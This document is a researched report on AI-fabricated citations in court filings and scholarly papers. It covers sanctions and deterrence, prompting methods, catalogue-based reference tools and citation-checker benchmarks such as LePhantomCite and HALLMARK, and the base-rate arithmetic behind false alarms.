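#### When an honest error looks like fraud

The main objection to automatic penalties is that an honest formatting error can look like a fabricated citation. Reference software may import the wrong record, for example, and indexes can omit real works.

Citation-checking software often flags real references by mistake. Badalova and Mayr ran five tools on three documents with 71 real references, and the tools wrongly flagged between 20 and 53 of them. At those rates, a paper with 40 real references would receive about 11 to 30 false alarms. The sample is small, but the result is a strong reason not to ban an author or reject a paper based on a program's output alone. Badalova and Mayr recommend checking each flagged reference by hand.

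The Ninth Circuit faced the same objection in *LNU*. It said that not every minor typographical error breaks the rules, then compared the false citations with the real ones the lawyers claimed to have meant.

| Citation in the brief | Supposedly intended |
|---|---|
| "Eduardo v. Garland", 28 F.4th 742 (2022) | *Udo v. Garland*, 32 F.4th 1198 (2022) |
| "Lay v. Holder", 729 F.3d 962 (2013) | *Lai v. Holder*, 764 F.3d 1098 (2014) |

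Someone might type "Lay" for "Lai" but is unlikely to get the volume, page and year wrong as well. Journals and conferences could therefore ask whether one or two ordinary slips would turn a real reference into the false one. They could also ask the author for a copy of the source before deciding, since an author who only made a formatting error can usually provide one.

Asking for the source separates citations with wrong details from invented works, but it doesn't show who was careless. In *Concord*, Anthropic's lawyers cited a real article in a filing but gave it a false title and false authors. They could have produced the article if asked, but the citation would still have needed correcting.

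### Do penalties deter?

Decisions about false citations kept increasing as penalties grew. Charlotin's database listed 239 American cases involving lawyers when Elrod wrote in February 2026, and 587 by October. After Clarke's six-figure penalty, the Oregon State Bar's general counsel told Frost that it was unlikely to be the last such case (*Unethical AI use in legal filings on the rise in Oregon*, 2026).

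The count also depends on how many lawyers use AI and how often judges notice the errors, so its rise does not prove that penalties fail. It might have risen faster without them. For the same reasons, the fall in the quarterly counts during 2026 is weak evidence that penalties work.

Decisions also come long after the conduct they punish. The first false citations in *Couvrette* date from January 2025, and the first sanctions from December. In another Oregon appeal, *Doiban*, the formula from *Ringo* gave a fine of at least $16,500. The court reduced it to $10,000, partly because the lawyer had explained himself before the *Ringo* decision came out. A penalty can't deter a brief already filed, so a fair test of deterrence would sort cases by when the brief was filed.

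Warnings sometimes fail. In June 2025, a Texas judge found that Hersh had acted recklessly in another lawsuit. He did not fine her but warned that similar conduct would probably lead to a fine. Her firm told the court that it had reinforced its standards of diligence and candour. About three months later, she filed the *Fletcher* brief. The earlier case may not have involved AI. This example also doesn't show how often warnings fail, because lawyers who took one seriously would not appear in a later order.

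Whether checking a brief saves money also depends on how often invented cases are caught. Suppose checking takes three hours at $300 an hour, or $900, and an unchecked brief has a 50% chance of containing two invented cases, which the court catches 20% of the time. With Oregon's fine of $500 per invented case, the expected fine is 0.5 × 0.2 × $1,000 = $100, much less than the cost of checking. If the court also awards the opponent $20,000 in fees, the expected cost of not checking rises to 0.5 × 0.2 × $21,000 = $2,100, and checking is cheaper.

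These figures are invented, but Clarke used the same reasoning to justify adding fees to the fine in *Couvrette*. "Attorneys weigh risks and rewards for a living", he wrote, and if they knew the fine in advance, some could decide that unchecked AI was worth the risk. The argument works best for lawyers who know the risk. Many of the lawyers in the previous section believed that their citations were real or that a colleague had checked them, and a higher fine would change their behaviour only if it made checking routine.

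Some judges intend their orders to warn other lawyers. The Eastern District of Pennsylvania ordered a New York lawyer to pay an organisation for practitioners in her field. It described the sanction as mainly "a lesson to other lawyers", though it is unknown whether the lesson reached them.

A crude test of whether penalties work is to compare lawyers with self-represented litigants. Lawyers have more to lose, so effective penalties should reduce their share of new cases, but it has stayed at about 40% of the American entries.

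No published study appears to separate the effect of penalties from the effects of rising AI use, better models and better detection. Researchers could try to do so using Florida's new rule, by checking random samples of filings from before and after it took effect, both in Florida and in a similar state without such a rule. Sampling filings rather than decisions about them would remove most of the detection problem, because the researchers would look for false citations whether or not a judge had noticed them. If false citations fell from 6 to 4 per 1,000 in Florida and from 6 to 5 in the other state, the estimated effect of the rule would be (4 − 6) − (5 − 6) = −1 per 1,000. That estimate would be sound only if AI use and the quality of the tools had changed about equally in both states.

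## Which checks catch fabricated citations

A lawyer or author can guard against fabricated citations when writing the prompt, while drafting, and before submitting the document. Careful prompting takes almost no effort, but it only changes how a model uses what it learned in training. The later checks mostly compare the citation with something outside the model, and they catch far more fabrications.

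### Wording the prompt

The best-tested safeguard at this stage is telling the model that it may decline. In Naboulsi's experiment, this permission cut fabrication sharply, but the prompts did not ask for citations. Chen, Yin and Zhou (2026) combined the permission with a request for citations in *LegalCiteBench*. They turned 1,000 real American court opinions into research questions and asked models to list, from memory, the cases each court had cited. They then repeated the questions with an added instruction that began, "If you are not certain about the exact legal citation, do not guess."

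The table covers answers that had little or no overlap with the court's list. It gives the share that named specific authorities instead of abstaining.

| Model | Original prompt | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100.0% | 62.7% |
| Qwen3 14B | 89.8% | 69.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 100.0% | 98.3% |

The instruction made two of the models abstain more often, but it did not help any of them find the right cases, and correct citations stayed near zero. A real case that the court did not cite also counts against the model, so these percentages are not fabrication rates. All three models are small, so the strongest commercial models may respond differently.

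A user can also ask a neutral question, though nobody appears to have measured whether "does bankruptcy pause the deadline?" produces fewer false citations than "argue that bankruptcy pauses the deadline". In the open models Naboulsi tested, leaving out the request for citations lowered fabrication by about 40 points, but that is little help to someone who needs a source.

The same is true of marking doubtful details as doubtful, although Kumar and Chopra's trivia tests suggest that it would help.

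There is better evidence for pasting in the document itself. Molfetta and colleagues found that the models they tested answered far more accurately when given the correct legal text. They scored answers rather than citations, but a user who has the document can also check any quotation against it. Providing only a link is less reliable because the model may never open it.

### Copying the reference from a catalogue

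A drafting tool can avoid relying on a model's memory by copying the reference from a catalogue. Rao and Callison-Burch built clibib, a program that takes a DOI or similar identifier and retrieves the record the publisher deposited. They tested it on the 931 papers for which three models with web search had already written references.

In the more successful version, the model wrote a reference, the program fetched the record, and the model then corrected the reference field by field. The share of references with every field correct rose from 50.9% to 78.3%, and accuracy across all fields rose from 83.6% to 91.5%. The revision introduced errors into only 0.8% of the fields that had been correct.

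In the other version, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 could call the program themselves while searching. Their accuracy across fields rose from 80.9% to 85.3%, but 4.8% of the fields that had been correct became wrong.

Rao and Callison-Burch conclude that it is better to separate searching from revising, but their comparison was not quite even. When revision was separate, clibib looked up each paper by the web address or DOI in the test set's records, while models that called clibib themselves had to find the identifier. The researchers had also used clibib to help build the answer key. An author who starts from the wrong DOI could get an accurate record of a paper they didn't mean to cite.

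The catalogue also has gaps. When the models called the program, 11.1% of lookups found nothing, rising to 18.2% in the field of artificial intelligence. The correction rarely worked if a model had substituted a different paper, and only two of the 14 clearest cases became fully correct.

In *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations*, Szeider (2026) has the model search DBLP, a catalogue of over six million computer-science publications, and choose an entry. A program then copies that entry directly into a file, so the model cannot alter it. Szeider tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 104 half-remembered descriptions, such as "Grassi's paper on computer virus from 2025", three times under each condition.

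| Outcome | Web search only | DBLP search, model writes the entry | DBLP search, program copies the entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right paper, every main field correct | 28.2% | 47.1% | 82.7% |
| Details or authors missing | 16.4% | 36.5% | 0.0% |
| Wrong details | 6.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Wrong paper | 18.6% | 15.1% | 15.7% |
| Nothing found | 30.1% | 1.3% | 1.6% |

This is close to the position of the lawyer who half-remembers the *Tarrow* case. Copying references from the catalogue eliminated corrupted ones, but the share of wrong papers hardly changed, because a vague description can fit several real papers. Checking that a paper exists can't catch a wrong paper with a correct reference, so the user still has to confirm that it is the one they meant. Szeider suggests having the model show the candidates and ask the user which is right.

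All 104 papers in the test came from DBLP, so the results apply to sources that the catalogue contains. A legal version could copy case names and reporter numbers from CourtListener in the same way, but its accuracy on half-remembered cases is unknown.

### Asking again, or asking several models

Someone without a suitable catalogue can ask several models the same question and keep only the references they agree on. The ten-model audit *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* found that 16.5% of the titles that only one model gave matched a real work, compared with 87.4% of those that two models gave and 95.6% of those that three or more gave.

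Asking one model the same question several times also helped. Titles that appeared in only one of three runs were real 28.6% of the time, and those that appeared in at least two were real 88.9% of the time. A model tends to repeat references it has learned, while the ones it invents vary from run to run.

Either method requires two or three times as many queries, and both work better for famous works. A genuine but obscure paper that appears in only one model's answers would fail the test, and so would the little-known case that a lawyer may need most. Matching answers can also be false. GPT-4, for example, repeatedly credited an invented textbook to Hillier and Lieberman. Agreement between two models from one company is probably weaker evidence than agreement between models from different companies. GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano had far more titles in common than most pairs.

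The audit also included a program trained to recognise unmatched references from their text alone. Its AUC was 0.876, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For references from models left out of its training data, the AUC averaged 0.834, but it was only 0.672 for one of those models, Kimi K2.5. Unmatched references had slightly fewer authors and seldom included "et al.". The program could help people decide which references to look up first, but a reference to a real paper by one author can look just as suspicious.

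### Letting the model test its own links

Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch tested their link-checking program on three models, which answered 435 expert questions and could replace bad links before finishing.

| Model | Dead links before | Dead links after | Final links the program could not classify |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 16.0% | 0.6% | 19.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1% | 0.1% | About 10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 0.8% | 20.2% |

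The improvement is large, but its exact size is uncertain. Elsewhere the paper reports that 1.8% of GPT-5.1's final links were hallucinated, which is more than the table's total for dead links. Many links also went unclassified because the site blocked the program or had a paywall. When the researchers opened 600 unclassified links in a real browser, 11% were neither working nor merely blocked. If that proportion holds for GPT-5.1, about 2% of its final links were bad but unclassified.

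GPT-5.1 also became more selective, giving 11.1 links per question compared with 46.4 in the earlier test without the program. The check takes few resources and works well for models that act on its warnings, which the much smaller GPT-5 nano often failed to do. The check shows only that a page exists, so it cannot detect a misrepresented source.

### How a citation checker works

Software that checks a finished document first has to split each citation into fields. It then looks up one field in a database, such as 997 F.2d 762 for *Aves v. Shah*, and compares the record with the other fields, allowing for abbreviations. To check a quotation or a claim, it has to open the opinion and read the pinpoint page. Finally, it determines whether any mismatch is an error.

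Scholarly checkers do the same with titles, authors and DOIs, usually in open indexes such as Crossref, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex. Parsing causes many of their mistakes, because PDF files often scramble a reference list. *Hallucination Detector* (2026), a test of the reference checker on AtomGPT.org, found that the checker's results can vary from run to run because a language model does the parsing.

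The final judgment about whether a citation is fabricated is harder than it looks, because databases omit some real sources. Much of the difference between good and bad checkers is in how they treat a missing record.

### LePhantomCite, a test for legal checkers

Liu and colleagues built a test set called LePhantomCite to measure how well AI can check court documents. It contains 1,000 excerpts from federal appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The researchers altered half of the excerpts to include errors of the five types described at the start. They also added 300 statements by older models about what a case decided, only 42 of which were right.

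GPT-5 worked through the excerpts as an agent, choosing each step itself. It could look up a citation in CourtListener, search the web, open an opinion or search the text. After each step it updated a list that marked every citation, quotation and holding as correct, hallucinated or pending. It could take up to 30 steps per excerpt and used 15.3 on average.

The researchers published two sets of results for GPT-5, and those in their blog post appear to come from an earlier run than those in the paper. For the paper, they also tested Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with the Opus 4.8 model. The table gives recall, the share of errors each system found.

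| Error type | GPT-5, blog post | GPT-5, paper | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-existent case | 100% | 100% | 93.5% |
| Name mismatch | 97.1% | 100% | 83.8% |
| Wrong pinpoint | 18.2% | 52.8% | 3.6% |
| Misquotation | 82.6% | 95.2% | 71.7% |
| Misrepresented content | 84.0% | 83.2% | 66.4% |
| All errors | 82.8% | 84.4% | 62.8% |

Searching made a large difference. Without it, GPT-5 found 58.2% of the errors in the paper's test.

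Every system did worst on pinpoint citations, mainly because free databases often lack the official page numbers. About a fifth of the opinions the agents opened had no usable text or no page numbers. It is unclear why GPT-5's pinpoint score rose so much between the two sets of results. The later score is based on only about 50 wrong page numbers.

The perfect score on non-existent cases calls for some caution, because the researchers used reporter series that do not exist, such as "Cal. Rptr. 4th", to ensure the inserted citations were false. Chatbots usually name a real series, which makes their fake citations harder to spot at a glance. But the volume and page they invent often belong to another case, as with *Varghese*, and GPT-5 caught nearly all errors of that kind too.

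False alarms are the bigger weakness. Only 40.8% of the passages that GPT-5 flagged contained an error, compared with 76.1% for Claude Code. But GPT-5 misses fewer errors, so it suits a user who wants to catch as many as possible and has time to check the false alarms.

Some false alarms come from gaps in the database. The test included 132 correct citations that a CourtListener search did not find. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% of them as false. GPT-5 flagged 25.0% and confirmed 40 of the others, for example by finding another opinion that cited the same case.

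Checking a full brief would also take much more work than checking these excerpts, which had a median of two citations each. Even so, GPT-5 reached its 30-step limit on 29.5% of the excerpts. The researchers did not test the agents on whole briefs, the longest of which, among those they collected, had over 1,000 citations.

The tool can help even careful lawyers. It found more than ten human errors in the original briefs, including a citation to "216 F.3d 659" for a case at 276 F.3d 659.

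### Checkers for scholarly references

Badalova and Mayr's July 2026 test included 33 references with problems in addition to the 71 real ones. The table shows how many problems each tool found, alongside the false alarms mentioned in the previous section.

| Tool | Problems found, of 33 | Real references wrongly flagged, of 71 |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
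| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

RefChecker missed only one problem, but more than half of its flags were wrong. HalluCiteChecker raised the fewest false alarms but missed nearly half of the problems. It searches only three databases of computing and preprint literature, which may explain some of its errors. Most of the problems (26 of 33) came from one document, so the tools could easily rank differently on other papers.

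A larger test, *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026), supports the same conclusion. It tested language models and other checkers on 2,526 references, some real and some with one of 14 kinds of error. The table shows six results from the main part of the test.

| Checker | Errors caught | Real references wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| DOI lookup alone | 21.8% | 4.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, from memory | 47.6% | 5.0% |
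| Claude Opus 4.7, from memory | 90.6% | 15.4% |
| GPT-5.1, from memory | 83.7% | 41.1% |
| GPT-5.1 with database lookups | 96.7% | 47.8% |
| Rule-based program, then Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.0% | 3.7% |

Giving GPT-5.1 access to databases helped it catch more errors but also led to more false alarms. The model tended to flag a reference as soon as one database had no match, although each database lacks many real papers. Kim and colleagues recommend flagging a reference only when several sources lack it or a record contradicts it, and having a person check unclear cases.

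The combination in the last row works similarly. A program called bibtex-updater uses rules to settle the clear cases and passes only the uncertain ones to a model that can look things up. This combination scored best in the test, but the researchers developed the program alongside the test and treat the score as an upper limit.

The models were least reliable on subtle errors, such as a title with one or two words changed or an author list taken from another paper. Many also tended to wrongly flag recent papers. GPT-5.1 flagged 75.9% of the real papers from 2024 and 2025 in a separate test set. A journal that publishes new research would often have this problem.

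### Why most flags can be wrong

If fabricated references are rare, most of a checker's flags can be wrong even when it seldom flags a real reference. Suppose a publisher screens 30,000 references and 1 in 300 is fabricated, which is close to the rates that Yin's team estimated for arXiv and PubMed Central. Suppose also that the checker finds every fabrication and wrongly flags only 1% of the real references, which is better than any tool described above. It would flag 100 fabricated references and 299 real ones.

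- Fabricated references flagged: 30,000 ÷ 300 = 100
- Real references flagged: 29,900 × 0.01 = 299
- Share of flags that are wrong: 299 ÷ (100 + 299) = 75%

At Claude Opus 4.7's error rates in *HALLMARK*, the checker would flag about 91 fabrications and 4,605 real references, so 98% of its flags would be wrong. Kim and colleagues assume a higher fabrication rate, 2%, and still find that even the best independent checkers are right on only one of every six to ten flags.

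False flags would affect many honest authors. If a paper has 40 real references and each has a 1% chance of being falsely flagged, independent of the others, the chance of at least one false flag is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about 33%. A journal that rejected papers on flags alone would reject about a third of such papers, so a person has to check each flagged item before anyone acts on it. ICLR, a machine-learning conference, ran an automatic checker on its 2026 submissions and reported a significant rate of false alarms. It rejected only papers with confirmed fabrications.

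The checker still saves labour. Reviewing 399 flags at five minutes each takes about 33 hours, while looking up all 30,000 references at one minute each would take 500 hours.

A checker is also far more useful on a chatbot's draft than on submissions in general. In the drafting test by Liu and colleagues, GPT-5.1 got 6.57% of its case citations wrong. In 1,000 such citations, the same hypothetical checker would flag 66 false ones and about nine real ones, so 88% of its flags would be right. The best time to run a checker is therefore before filing, when the person who used the AI can still fix the document.

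### Who can open the databases

Self-represented litigants often cannot complete these checks. U.S. court opinions are in the public domain, but PACER, the federal courts' records system, charges by the page, and commercial services may charge up to $100 for a single search. CourtListener is free but incomplete. Liu and colleagues extracted 27,949 different case citations from the briefs they collected, and CourtListener had no match for 2,854 of them, about 10%. Most of the unmatched citations were Westlaw or Lexis numbers.

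A litigant who finds a case in CourtListener can confirm that it exists and read it for free, but can't see there whether a later court has overruled it. If the search finds nothing, the litigant can't tell whether the case is invented or is real but available only through a paid service. A rule like Florida's, which makes every filer certify that the authorities exist, is therefore harder to satisfy for litigants who rely on free searches.

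Canada has a better arrangement because CanLII, a non-profit database run by the country's law societies, has free judgments from every Canadian court and is generally complete from 2001 onwards. An Ontario tribunal therefore reasoned that checking the cases an AI cites takes only "a simple search on CanLII". But when the researchers published their blog post, CanLII did not allow automated agents, so free checking software could not use it.

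Liu and colleagues argue that American courts should provide free access to all opinions in an official form with page numbers. This would help people check citations by hand and remove a major cause of missed pinpoints and false alarms in software. Collecting, formatting and hosting the opinions would cost money, and the researchers do not estimate how much.

Free access would also help only those who look. It might have helped Schwartz in *Mata*, but not the five lawyers in *Lexos*.

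### Screening by court staff

The researchers also suggest that courts check citations automatically when a document arrives, or just before. Clerks already screen some filings from self-represented litigants, and Stanford University and Los Angeles County have built AI tools to check for defects in default judgments, which are rulings against a party who never responded. Screening would catch false citations even when the opponent has no lawyer to check them.

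Its main drawback is the staff time needed to clear false alarms. Suppose a court receives filings with 20,000 real citations. If CourtListener lacks 10% of them and the software wrongly flags a quarter of those, as GPT-5 did in the test, gaps in the database alone would produce 500 false alarms. A clerk would need about 83 hours to clear them at ten minutes each. Giving the software access to Westlaw would reduce that work but add a subscription fee.

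Screening could also encourage carelessness, since some lawyers would probably treat passing the court's software check as approval of the filing. A court could limit this risk by stating that the software checks only whether the cited cases exist.

The court could send the flagged citations back to the filer and ask for a copy of each case, which would put most of the work on the person responsible for the citations. But a self-represented litigant who has cited a real case available only on Westlaw may be unable to supply a copy. A clerk with access to Westlaw should look for the case before the court treats the citation as false.
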